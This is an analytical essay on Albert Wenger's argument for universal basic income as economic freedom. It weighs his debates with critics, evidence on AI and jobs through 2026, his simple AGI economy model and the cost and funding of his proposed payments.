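# Albert Wenger's case for universal basic income in an age of automation

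## Wenger's argument that basic income is economic freedom

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, whatever their income, work or family situation. Thomas Paine proposed something like it in 1795, and the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Martin Luther King Jr. later supported versions of it. Its recent backers in the technology industry mostly defend it as a remedy for jobs lost to machines. Albert Wenger, a managing partner at the New York venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, defends it instead as a form of economic freedom. He argues that people who can meet their basic needs without a job are free in a way that most people today are not, and that a society of such people could welcome automation.

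Wenger makes his living from companies that automate work. According to the preface to *The World After Capital*, his book on the subject, he grew up in Germany, studied economics and computer science at Harvard, wrote a doctorate at MIT on how information technology changes the organisation of companies, and later backed firms such as Etsy and MongoDB. He developed most of the argument on his blog, Continuations.

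Friedman's version was a negative income tax (NIT), under which people with incomes below a threshold receive money and people above it pay. Suppose the threshold is $24,000 a year and the rate is 50 per cent. Someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone who earns $12,000 receives $6,000, and someone who earns $24,000 neither pays nor receives. A UBI of $12,000, combined with a 50 per cent tax on every dollar earned, leaves all three with the same money. But people receive a UBI whatever they earn, while NIT payments depend on an assessment of income, which matters to anyone about to quit a job.

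### How his reasons changed

In *Basic Income Update*, a Continuations post, Wenger traces his interest in basic income to a series of posts about employment towards the end of 2012 and to research he began in 2013. *More on Basic Income Guarantee* is undated but probably comes from 2013, because Wenger mentions having advertised for a research assistant earlier that week. At the time, he wanted a guaranteed income because he saw "the end of work as we know it" coming.

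He made much the same case in a talk at TEDxNewYork. His write-up of the talk is undated, but on the Union Square Ventures page that opens with *Undoing Incumbent Marketplaces*, it comes a few posts after one he wrote on 7 January 2015. A later Continuations post, also undated but probably from 2015, cites the talk and offers what he called another way of framing the problem, based on the need to "go past capital". In it he named knowledge as the critical factor of the coming age, though he would soon name attention instead. He wrote that the agrarian order worked reasonably well as long as the interests of landowners and peasants overlapped, until industrial technology ended that overlap. He argued that information technology was now separating the interests of capitalists and workers in the same way. He thought policies such as quantitative easing and austerity propped up capital in the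 mistaken belief that it was still the scarce factor.

*Basic Income Update* appears to date from January 2016, since it mentions the Swiss referendum due that year and Wenger's coming talk at the DLD 2016 conference. In it he recast the issue as a shift in scarcity "from capital to attention". On May Day 2017 he added, in another Continuations post, that a basic income was central to a new social contract but would not suffice, because people also needed control over computation and information. The most compact statement of the mature argument is his speech to New York University's 72nd annual labour conference, which Union Square Ventures posted on 1 July 2019 as *Universal Basic Income: An Introduction*. Wenger had first presented automation as the reason for a basic income, but within about six years he was arguing that a basic income makes automation possible.

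The second edition of the book, now online, keeps UBI in that role. In the chapter *Informational Freedom*, Wenger still treats economic freedom as the basis for other freedoms, since even a low UBI would cover internet access. The chapter presents AI as a tool for individuals, through software agents that deal with large platforms on their behalf.

### From scarce land to scarce attention

In an Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) interview on *The World After Capital*, Wenger told Rob Johnson that every age has a binding constraint, one shortage that limits everything else. Hunter-gatherers were short of food. Agriculture moved the constraint to arable land, and industry moved it to capital, by which he means physical things like machines and railways. He thinks the world now has enough capital, by a modest standard. In the *World After Capital* excerpt on economic freedom, he says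 that humanity has the technology to feed, clothe and house everyone, though he doesn't say that it does so. He argues that the scarce resource is now attention, meaning what people spend their time and minds on.

Markets dealt well with the shortage of capital, but Wenger argues that they can't be relied on to allocate attention. Markets need prices, and no price can exist for some of the most important uses of attention. Large asteroids, for example, strike only every few million years, which is too rare for anyone to build a trade in preventing them. He thinks the same is true of averting a climate catastrophe, working on the foundations of science, and finding a purpose in life. If attention is left to prices, people will give too little of it to these things and too much to earning and spending money.

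Most human attention today goes into what Wenger calls the job loop, in which people sell their labour and spend the wage on goods and services that other people make by selling theirs. Economists often cite agriculture's fall from 90 per cent of American jobs in 1780 to under 3 per cent as evidence that new jobs replace old ones. Wenger sees in the same figures an activity that once filled most people's days and became a minor one, and he would like paid labour to shrink the same way. In the NYU speech he pictured it falling from 80 per cent or more of human attention to something "barely noticeable" within a century. By 2022, on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he had a much less radical target of 20 or 30 per cent.

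Wenger expects a guaranteed income to free this attention. He calls people economically free if they can meet their basic needs without having to sell their labour or depend on somebody else. Tenured professors, the wealthy and pensioners with savings already have this freedom, but many Americans don't. He cites a survey in which over two-thirds of respondents said they did not have the money for a $1,000 emergency. Everyone needs air, but nobody has to arrange their life around getting it, and he argues that a UBI would make the same true of food, clothing and shelter. People would still buy these things in ordinary markets, which he prefers to government provision, but they would no longer have to enter the job loop first. They could spend the time they gained in the knowledge loop, his name for the cycle of learning, creating and sharing knowledge, including art.

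In the *World After Capital* excerpt on UBI as a moral imperative, Wenger argues that people should get a basic income without earning it because knowledge is a common inheritance. People pay for the electricity they use, but no one alive did anything to deserve being born after its invention. Academic defenders of UBI tend to begin from property instead. Karl Widerquist's *Universal Basic Income* (2024) opens with the observation that most people may not build, farm, hunt or fish without an owner's permission, so the law in effect requires them to take a job. Wenger comes close to this when he recalls Paine and Thomas Jefferson, who foresaw that free land would run out and citizens would be forced to work for others. I think Widerquist's version is stronger, if only because it doesn't depend on a theory of historical ages and would hold just as well if capital were still scarce.

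The weakest step in Wenger's argument is the one from free time to solved problems. An astronomer with a basic income has time to look for asteroids but still needs a telescope, and somebody has to decide to pay for it. Wenger partly conceded this when he told Johnson that society as a whole has to decide that such a thing is important. But when Bethany McLean, a host of *Capitalisn't*, asked whether the growth of knowledge needed some explicit mechanism or could rely on human curiosity, he firmly chose curiosity.

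### Against "mitigation"

Wenger objected to the word "Mitigation" in the title of his session at NYU. He summed up the usual pitch for UBI as "Automation will take away your job, but here is some money" and called this framing deeply problematic. He said it makes UBI look at best like one more welfare policy and at worst like opium for the people, a way of keeping workers docile while capitalists get richer.

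Wenger also objected, based on his account of history, that compensating people for lost jobs assumes they ought to have jobs. It treats the recipient as a casualty of the Industrial Age, and the best it can offer is the old arrangement with less pain. If the payment is instead a form of freedom, leaving the job loop can be a gain, and automating a task is good for the person who used to do it.

The argument from freedom also doesn't depend on automation destroying jobs. Someone stuck with a bad employer or a violent spouse could use the money even at full employment. A payment justified by lost jobs has to wait for the losses, and it loses its justification if they never come. Wenger does expect automation to disrupt the labour market, and in the same speech he blamed it, together with globalisation, for two decades in which the gains from growth went mainly to owners of capital.

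### The walk-away option

The most concrete part of Wenger's case is what he calls the walk-away option. A person whose basic needs are covered can refuse or leave a job, a relationship or a city. Being able to refuse a job gives workers bargaining power, even if they never do so.

In the *World After Capital* excerpt on the labour market, Wenger illustrates this with an offer of $5 an hour to watch someone's dog. A minimum wage would forbid the deal, but he sees no reason for government to interfere if the sitter likes dogs or can watch several at once while writing a blog post. He argues that minimum wages exist to prevent exploitation, which is possible because people cannot walk away from a bad offer. If they could, in his view, wages could be left to settle at any level. He does not claim to know whether a job at McDonald's would then pay $5, $15 or $30 an hour.

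This was among his earliest arguments. In *More on Basic Income Guarantee* he complained that a minimum wage rules out unpaid internships and jobs like the one a friend took for a year, as a bicycle messenger in Manhattan, for the thrill of it. He also thought the minimum wage would do more damage as automation became a real alternative to hiring. Still, he admitted that without a basic income, delivery marketplaces such as Postmates might turn into "a race to the bottom".

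Because UBI would let anyone turn down a job, Wenger expects employers to both pay a lot more for dirty and dangerous work and invest in machines to do it. He sees the higher labour costs as a benefit of UBI, though most people would see them as a drawback, because they push automation first towards the work that people least want to do. He also expects more people to volunteer to care for the elderly or clean up the environment. He sometimes calls UBI "seed money for everyone", and expects more small businesses, since someone who wants to open a restaurant could leave a job to try.

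This argument depends on the size of the payment. A worker can refuse $5 an hour if the basic income covers rent and food, but not if it covers only half of them. If the minimum wage has also been abolished, a worker with the smaller payment is less protected than before.

### Whose power does it strengthen?

Critics on the left pressed this point. In *Why the Tech Elite Is Getting Behind Universal Basic Income* (Vice, 2015), Nathan Schneider described a basic income movement among investors and founders, including Wenger. He drew on the political theorist Kathi Weeks, who supports a basic income but warns about a low one. If the payment is too small to live on, workers still cannot quit, but employers can cut wages because the state makes up part of the difference, which leaves workers with less leverage. Schneider added that funding the payments from existing welfare programmes instead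 of taxes on the rich could create a vast underclass dependent on whoever issues them. He concluded that a basic income designed by venture capitalists was more likely to reinforce their power than to strengthen the poor, and he wanted one that came out of the struggles of the people who need it.

Wenger replied the next day, in *Vice on Universal Basic Income: A Response*. Schneider had portrayed him as worried about the apps his firm funds. Wenger said he loved them, though he agreed that society had needed reforms in the past to spread the benefits of technology. On wages he claimed the exact opposite of Schneider, arguing that companies such as McDonald's and Walmart have power over workers because workers cannot walk away, and that UBI would let them. He said existing programmes don't do this because many of them tie people to a place, as public housing does, or are not guaranteed. He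 called the question of who benefits legitimate, but said Schneider had asserted an answer without showing how a basic income won from below would differ from the one Wenger proposed.

Wenger's reply on wages is a good one if the payment is enough to live on, but it doesn't answer Weeks's warning, which was about a payment too small to live on. Wenger was also a little unfair in saying that Schneider had shown no difference between the two kinds of basic income. Schneider's article names two differences, the size of the payment and who pays for it.

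Some of Wenger's other proposals support the suspicion. In *Basic Income and On Demand Services* he says that on-demand companies should strongly support basic income, and that with it the legal distinction between employees and contractors "should go away entirely". If the minimum wage also ended, workers would give up two legal protections in return for a payment that a future legislature could cut, while firms that rely on contract labour would benefit immediately.

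Wenger's plan for software agents is evidence against the idea that he aims to entrench big technology companies. He wants drivers to have a legal right to use programs that play Uber off against its rivals, and he estimates that if competition cut Uber's share of each fare from 25 per cent to 5, the company's value might fall from $90 billion to $10 billion. However, the plan would suit new companies, which venture capitalists like Wenger invest in.

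The suspicion continued after the exchange. By 2018 Schneider, in *Bargaining with Robots*, was calling basic income a new article of faith in Silicon Valley, and Douglas Rushkoff (2018), in *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, called the plan "a tool for our further enslavement". Wenger answers this kind of charge in the moral imperative excerpt. He says that poor people in the United States are too busy with one or more jobs to run for office or organise, and sometimes even to vote on a weekday. Money that buys them time would make them harder to keep quiet. This answer is plausible and meets Schneider's demand for organised power better than anything in the 2015 reply, but it too depends on a payment large enough to let people drop a shift.

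### Doubts about his view of markets

McLean and her co-host, the economist Luigi Zingales, challenged the other half of the theory, the claim that markets fail at allocating attention. Zingales thought Wenger was conflating three problems. First, knowledge is a public good, so markets produce too little of it. Second, some risks are so hard to forecast that we can learn almost nothing about them from prices. A student of his had found that during the Cuban missile crisis, companies based in likely target cities lost more value than others, yet the market as a whole fell by only about 2 or 3 per cent. Third, things like friendship and time with one's children have no price, but Zingales would not call that a market failure, because people know what their own time is worth and are themselves at fault if they spend it badly.

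Wenger answered only the third point. He said attention does have a price, because advertisers buy it, and so platforms like YouTube build systems to capture as much of it as they can. People facing such a system do not control their time "in any meaningful fashion". This is a fair reply to the charge of personal failure, but it also raises a problem for his own argument. If platforms are that good at capturing attention, they may well capture the hours that a basic income frees. Wenger argues that economic freedom has to come with informational freedom, meaning control over one's devices, and psychological freedom, meaning habits of mind that help people notice where their attention goes. So UBI cannot free attention by itself, and he doesn't claim that it can.

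Zingales also doubted that the payment suited its purpose. He said unemployment insurance can provide a safety net, and he would put universal health insurance first. As for knowledge, he noted that universities guarantee professors an income only after careful selection, and even then worry about who will stop doing research. Wenger replied that not everyone has to produce great work, as long as many more people get the chance. Zingales answered that wanting more people in the knowledge loop "doesn't mean that you should pay a universal basic income to everybody", and that plenty of them might prefer video games. Wenger then cited the Apollo programme, which America managed when high schools did not require mathematics. The example shows that talent can emerge without compulsion, but it has little bearing on whether a grant to selected people would be cheaper than a payment to all. Wenger's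 better answer is the walk-away option, which loses its point if someone first has to judge who deserves it.

After Wenger had left the conversation, the hosts discussed his premise that capital is no longer scarce. McLean found it naive, arguing that somebody has to finance physical capital and that whoever controls the finance decides who gets to use it. Zingales compared the claim to telling a starving child that the world has enough land to feed everyone. Wenger partly answers this objection in his book, where he says the open question is distribution and offers UBI as the means of it. Zingales's healthcare example is harder for Wenger to answer. "Enough" has a fairly clear meaning for food and shelter, but Zingales was not sure that the world has enough physical capital to give everybody long-lasting healthcare. Wenger counts healthcare among the needs a basic income can cover because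 he expects technology to make it far cheaper.

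## Whether AI will leave enough paid work

Wenger's argument from freedom would hold even at full employment, but his hope that the job loop will shrink and much of the urgency in his writing depend on machines taking over most paid work. Many economists and investors think they won't. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made one of the best-known statements of that view in a June 2014 blog post rejecting the idea that robots would take everyone's job.

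### Andreessen and the lump of labour

Andreessen (2014) also set out the argument as a series of tweets. He said that people who fear robots will take their jobs commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. Citing Milton Friedman, he argued that human wants and needs are infinite, so there is always more to do, and he thought 200 years of history confirmed this. Anyone who still expects mass unemployment, he said, must believe either that people will stop wanting new things or that most of them won't be able to adapt to the new jobs. He thought the first belief went against human nature. On the second, an economist friend told him that most people are like horses, with only manual labour to offer. Andreessen refused to believe this, and said that smartphones would soon give almost everyone access to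 education and a global market.

He wanted workers who lose out to have better access to education, markets that could quickly create new jobs, and a strong safety net, which he expected growth to make easy to pay for. He imagined a world in which machines supply free food, housing and healthcare, and billions of people spend their lives on art, science and exploration.

That world is very close to Wenger's Knowledge Age, as Wenger said in his reply on Continuations in July 2014. He complained that Andreessen mostly avoided the question of distribution. Making music and cleaning up the environment usually pay nothing, while teaching, nursing and basic research pay badly. Crowdfunding could support some of this work, but the money still has to come from someone, and nearly half of Americans had no savings. This is a good reply, because infinite wants guarantee that there will be things worth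 doing, but not that anybody will pay a person to do them.

In a second reply on Continuations, in August 2014, Wenger responded to the appeal to history. He wrote that venture capitalists often fund ideas that have failed before because they ask what has changed since. Electric cars, for example, failed until batteries got cheaper. During the first industrial revolution, he argued, machines supplied mechanical power and people could still sell their brain power, but now machines were supplying brain power too. He also wrote that the history was less comforting than Andreessen made it sound, since farm jobs had disappeared far faster than factory jobs appeared, and the early factory jobs were awful. He worried that, at a minimum, the same would happen again. He was less worried, though "not dismissive", about people never finding anything to replace the lost jobs.

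The comparison with start-ups helps only a little. It shows that past failure doesn't prove an idea will fail again, but most ideas that failed once probably do, and investors can accept that because a few successes pay for the rest. Wenger's point about brain power is stronger because it gives a specific reason why the old pattern might not continue.

### What the replicator proves

Wenger later described the opposite mistake in *The Magic Employment Fallacy*, an undated Continuations post. He uses the term for the belief that growth from automation must always create enough new jobs. His counterexample is the replicator from Star Trek, a device that can make anything without human help. Demand for replicators soars as people keep thinking of new things to make, but existing replicators make the new ones, so the economy grows enormously without anyone being hired.

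The example shows a possibility that Andreessen's either/or leaves out. The people in it have endless new wants and may be able to learn new skills, but they still have no jobs because a machine can meet each new want more cheaply than they can.

But Wenger defines the replicator as needing no labour, so his conclusion follows from the definition. This refutes the claim that growth must *always* bring jobs, but gives no reason to think that growth without jobs is likely or near. Real robots need repairs, energy and raw materials, and somebody has to be responsible for their mistakes. As long as people do any of this work, growth will create some demand for their labour.

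Wenger accepts that one kind of job would survive the replicator, because some customers value a thing for having been made by a person. He calls these jobs "human qua human", a term he credits to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. He can imagine a beautiful, highly automated world that values such work deeply, though he thinks getting there is the real challenge. How many people could earn a living this way depends on who has money to spend. If most income went to the owners of the machines, musicians and cooks might still find plenty of work, but mainly serving those owners.

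### Cheaper work and the demand for it

Wenger observes that people have recently begun to cite the Jevons paradox more often than the lump of labour fallacy. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noted that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, applies the idea to office work. In a note for Apollo (2026), he explains that when technology makes a task more efficient, its cost falls and people consume more of it. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he expects the number of firms and workers in law, accounting and consulting to grow. This is plausible for law at least, since many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer.

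Angelo doubts that the history of automation is so encouraging. Accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew, and the gains went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants. He also cites contrary evidence from a December 2025 report by the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages were growing faster in the 100 or so occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market.

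Wenger answers the general argument on Continuations, in *More Lazy Employment Thinking: Jevons Paradox Edition*, without mentioning Slok. He says that it holds only if markets are competitive, because a monopolist can keep prices high and take the savings as profit. Demand must also respond strongly to price. Total work equals units produced times the labour in each unit. If AI saves 50 per cent of the labour per unit, output has to double to keep the same number of people busy; if it saves 90 per cent, output has to grow tenfold, and if it saves 99 per cent, a hundredfold. Demand for food could never grow enough, because people can eat only so much.

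Wenger says tenfold growth clearly won't happen for many products, and for that reason alone he rejects the simple version of the paradox. But a product-by-product test is too strict. Cheaper food didn't create more farm work, but it left people with money for other things, and making those things gave jobs to people who would once have farmed. The test should be whether total output grows enough. If output per worker rises by 2 per cent a year, it takes about 116 years to rise tenfold, and rich countries have experienced something close to that without running out of jobs. The same change within 15 years would be much harder to absorb, especially if AI could also do the new jobs.

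Wenger then considers the whole economy. If wages fall, people have less to spend, but if prices fall even faster, they can still buy more. His short answer to whether demand will grow enough is "we don't know".

A reader commenting on his post raises an objection that many economists would share. Under the principle of comparative advantage, human labour has a place even if AI does everything better. Computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest of the work to them. However, the principle does not show how well the remaining work would pay.

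In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computers can do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a translator's work could earn $6 elsewhere, no employer has a reason to pay the translator more than $6 for that hour.

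That limit could be above or below what people earn today, depending on how much computing it takes to do their jobs. But computing power grows faster than the number of workers, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, approaches zero. In Restrepo's economy, people could always have jobs, as Andreessen predicts, and still need another source of income, as Wenger argues.

### Coders and the 2026 job figures

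Wenger thinks AI has already produced a surplus of workers in one occupation. In *Automated Software*, a 2026 Continuations post, he describes programming with Anthropic's AI model Claude and says that work that once took days, months or even years now takes minutes, hours or days. He expects the world to produce more software than ever, as Jevons would predict, but he also sees "a glut of coders". For several decades, coding was a sure way to a well-paid job. He now expects more openings in product management, because deciding what to build has become harder than building it.

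Wenger says the job market for coders would already be horrendous if large companies were better at realising productivity gains. Managers have little reason to cut staff when their power depends on how many people work in their department.

The overall US figures for 2026 show no collapse in employment. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, a little over 0.1 per cent of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) compares this with the bank's figure of 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. In August the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected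 AI to affect entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). But technology companies, which announced the most of any industry, cut 178,450 jobs, a rise of 16 per cent. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's cuts, up 160 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data. AI accounted for 28 per cent of cuts in November. Inland News Today quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too.

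These counts can err in either direction. A company that hired too many people may blame AI for its layoffs, while one that stops recruiting announces no cuts. Hiring figures probably matter more for Wenger's coders. Angelo cites Stanford research which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent since 2022, mostly because young people weren't being hired. Faisal (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that a Stanford study from August 2026 put the shortfall at about 19 per cent.

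Wenger's explanation for the delay has some support. The sceptics in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* also say that bosses keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. But the CFi.CN summary notes that large companies that adopt AI have cut relatively more staff, the opposite of what Wenger's account would suggest. His explanation is also hard to disprove in a good year, because it fits both low and high layoffs, so the next recession will be a better test.

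### Wenger's model of an AGI economy

In *Modeling The AGI Economy* (2026), another Continuations post, Wenger returned to the question of whether prices or incomes would fall faster. He suspected the answer depended on two policies: keeping markets competitive and maintaining people's purchasing power through a basic income or a negative income tax. To test this, he used Claude to build an interactive model in which wages, prices, profits and savings affect one another.

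Production in the model consists of many tasks. AI does some and people do the rest, an approach Wenger takes from Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu. AI's share starts at 30 per cent and rises over 40 periods towards a level the user chooses. Another setting controls how easily AI can substitute for people. Everything can get cheap if substitution is easy, but if it is hard, the tasks left to people hold back the rest of the economy, so labour stays essential.

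N identical firms sell the output. Each decides how much to produce, knowing that more output will lower the price. In the textbook version, if a 1 per cent price rise cuts demand by 1 per cent, two firms charge twice their costs, while 30 firms charge only about 3 per cent above theirs. Changes in N represent antitrust policy, regulation and open standards.

The model divides the population into ten equal groups of households, which start with unequal amounts of capital. Each group's capital in the next period equals its current capital, minus depreciation, plus its savings from after-tax income. Richer groups save a larger share of that income, so the gap between them and the rest compounds.

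Income after tax follows from a negative income tax:

y_net = (1 − t)y + tȳ

Here y is a household's income before tax, t is the tax rate and ȳ is the mean income. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent and the mean income is $80,000, so tȳ is $32,000. A household with no income ends up with $32,000. A household on $80,000 pays $32,000 and gets $32,000 back, so it still has $80,000. A household on $200,000 keeps $120,000 after tax and gets the same $32,000, so it ends up with $152,000. The formula is therefore a flat tax plus a basic income of tȳ for everyone. It always balances, because the average household ends up with (1 − t)ȳ + tȳ, which equals ȳ.

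The payment grows with the economy, unlike the fixed $1,000 a month that Wenger has proposed elsewhere. But all the revenue goes back to households, which leaves nothing for schools or roads. The tax also falls equally on wages and income from capital. This is essential, since a tax on wages alone would raise very little once AI did most of the work. Wenger acknowledges that taxing both equally is far from current policy, which taxes labour more heavily.

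He describes four preset scenarios, all with a high level of automation:

| Preset | Competition | Negative income tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | Two firms | None | Output soars and the labour share collapses. The poorest tenth can buy less than before. |
| Competition Only | 30 firms | None | Prices fall dramatically and the poorest tenth does better than in the dystopia, but inequality keeps growing. |
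| Redistribution Only | Two firms | 40 per cent | Inequality shrinks, but prices stay high and the payments in effect subsidise monopoly profits. |
| AI Utopia | Competitive markets | Moderate | Output grows, prices fall and inequality stays low. The poorest tenth gains along with everyone else. |

Wenger takes this as support for his view that neither policy is enough alone. The presets make a clear case for redistribution but a less clear one for competition, because he doesn't say what happens to the purchasing power of the poorest tenth under redistribution alone. Under his formula, a 40 per cent tax leaves everyone with at least 40 per cent of the mean income, which includes monopoly profits. If output rises sharply with two firms, as it does in the dystopia, the poorest tenth should gain a great deal from the tax alone, unless the tax badly reduces output. Competition would then help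 by raising output further, but it wouldn't be necessary.

Wenger's finding that both policies matter also follows partly from his choice of which policies to include. He names wider ownership of capital as a possible third but leaves it out of the model. He also leaves out "human qua human" jobs and sectors that are hard to automate, both of which might keep wages up. He has not calibrated the model to real data. He calls it "entirely vibe coded", meaning that Claude wrote the code from his instructions, and warns that it may contain bugs. In his post on Jevons, he wrote that economists can easily "write down models that will give you almost any result you want". His model is useful for seeing how wages, prices and ownership interact, but it can't show which of the four outcomes is likely.

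### Income without bargaining power

A user of the model sets the tax rate with a slider, but in a real country people with power would set it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could leave those people with little reason to be generous. They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that companies and governments everywhere will be in that position once AI does most of the work.

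If AI leaves too little paid work, being able to quit will stop giving workers bargaining power just when Wenger's case most depends on it. Quitting gives a worker leverage only if the employer would miss the work. When a machine can do the job for less, the employer loses nothing, and even a general strike would not stop production. People would depend for their income on whoever controlled the machines or the government, and they would have no labour to withhold if their basic income shrank.

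Wenger comes closest to this problem when he cites a 2025 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul. In it, oligarchs who own the technology can either pay for a UBI or block AI to preserve the middle class as customers, and paying can be the better choice. Wenger says this fits his intuition. It would give the powerful a selfish but not very secure reason to pay. An owner who hands out $100 for people to buy $100 worth of goods has given the goods away, unless the extra sales help in another way, such as by spreading fixed costs. The oligarchs would also still decide how much to pay.

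His older argument, that a basic income would give poor people time to vote, organise and run for office, is a better answer, because votes still count when labour loses its bargaining power. Pensioners no longer work, yet they defend their pensions very effectively at elections. But they live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had to keep up such payments when it needed hardly anyone's labour. Drago and Laine's argument is therefore also a reason to introduce a basic income early, while workers can still put pressure on employers and governments. If governments wait for mass unemployment, as the compensation argument requires, people might no longer have the power to insist on a basic income.

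## What a basic income would cost and how Wenger would pay for it

A country that introduced a basic income before AI displaced many workers would have to pay for it out of its existing economy. Wenger thinks the United States could do this. In the *World After Capital* excerpt on affordability, which he posted on Continuations, he proposes $1,000 a month for everyone over 18, $400 for those over 12 and $200 for each younger child. He sets the lower rates partly because children cost less to support, since siblings can share a room, and partly because he doesn't want to encourage parents to have more children to "skim" the children's income.

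### What the payment buys

Wenger's sample monthly budget for an adult includes $300 for housing, $300 for food, $100 for transport and $50 for internet access and equipment. The remaining $250 is for everything else, including clothes and any healthcare the person has to pay for. He admits that the payments might seem extremely low, but says they are meant to cover needs, not to make anyone well off. He expects the cost of meeting these needs to fall while the government phases in the UBI and phases out other programmes.

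US consumer prices rose by roughly 36 per cent between 2015, the year of Wenger's figures, and 2025, so $1,000 now buys about what $735 bought then, slightly less than the sample budget. Computers got cheaper, but food and housing make up four-fifths of the budget, and rents rose faster than prices in general. An adult would now need about $1,360 a month to match Wenger's original proposal.

Wenger's $12,000 a year would still be a modest income. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that even $15,000 a year is slightly below the poverty line for a single person. On $12,000, many people could afford to leave a job only by sharing a home or moving somewhere cheap.

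In 2015 the United States had about 248 million adults, 25 million children aged 12 to 17 and 48 million younger children. Wenger's basic income would have paid adults $2.98 trillion a year and each group of children about $0.12 trillion, for a gross cost of $3.2 trillion. Wenger rounds this to about $3 trillion, or 17 per cent of GDP. With today's population of a little over 340 million, the same payments would cost about $3.5 trillion, or 11 per cent of a much larger GDP. Most of the fall in that percentage comes from inflation, which has reduced the payments' real value. If they had kept up with prices, the cost would be around $4.7 trillion, or 15 per cent of GDP.

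Dynan and colleagues estimate the cost at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Their figure is higher because they assume a payment of $15,000 to every person, including children.

### From gross to net cost

Wenger complains that almost everyone who calls a UBI unaffordable looks at the gross cost. Much of the money would come back as tax, because he would tax income from the first dollar. A single person who earns $10,000 now owes no federal income tax. At Wenger's rate of 25 per cent, that person would receive $12,000 and pay $2,500 in tax, a gain of $9,500 before any loss of benefits, but the gross cost includes the full $12,000.

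In the book excerpt, Wenger estimates that people who now pay no income tax would contribute $0.3 trillion in this way. People who already pay it would receive about half of the $3 trillion and return another $0.4 trillion in tax at 25 per cent. A carbon tax, which Wenger wants anyway, would bring in $0.3 trillion. In the 2019 NYU speech, *Universal Basic Income*, he relied on a higher tax rate and savings from existing programmes.

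| | Book excerpt | 2019 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | $3 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Income tax from the first dollar | 25 per cent | 35 per cent, with fewer deductions |
| Money that comes back as income tax | $0.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Net cost | $2.3 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Next source of money | Carbon tax, $0.3 trillion | Programme savings, $0.5 trillion |
| Still to find | $2 trillion | $1 trillion |

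In the speech, Wenger suggests raising the last $1 trillion through some combination of a carbon tax, a tax on financial transactions and a value-added tax (VAT), which the presidential candidate Andrew Yang favoured.

The estimate for the 35 per cent tax looks cautious. Americans reported about $12 trillion of income on their 2019 tax returns. A 35 per cent tax on all of it would have raised $4.2 trillion, about $2.5 trillion more than the income tax actually raised, and Wenger counts on only $1.8 trillion.

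But net cost can also make a plan sound less painful than it is. A single person earning $60,000 paid about $6,400 in federal income tax in 2019. Under the flat tax, this person would have paid $21,000 and received $12,000, ending up $2,600 worse off. Single people without children would have broken even at earnings of about $45,000. Wenger's $1.5 trillion is what remains after subtracting the losses of everyone above their break-even points from the gains of everyone below them. The taxes needed for the last $1 trillion would be additional. The country has the money for his plan, but many people with ordinary salaries would have to agree to pay for it.

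Wenger calls his calculation "completely static" because it leaves out any growth a UBI might bring. It also leaves out any revenue lost because people work less. In a German trial that paid people 1,200 euros a month, the state lost about 90 euros a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, as Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner report in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). The same percentage of Wenger's gross cost would be about $250 billion a year. That loss would be manageable, but the estimate may be too low because nobody in the trial faced a higher tax rate to fund the payments.

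### Who loses when a UBI replaces welfare

Schneider also objected to the funding. He wrote that most of the technology investors who promote basic income don't propose to pay for it themselves and would "prefer that the needy foot the bill for everyone else". Wenger replied on Continuations that this made no sense, because he and others pay the taxes that fund existing programmes. He argued that welfare is already redistribution and that a UBI makes it "explicit and direct".

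This explains who pays for welfare now, but Schneider was asking who would lose if the money went elsewhere. If a government that spends $1,000 on one poor family instead divides it equally among that family and nine others, taxpayers pay the same amount, but the poor family loses $900 and the other nine gain $100 each.

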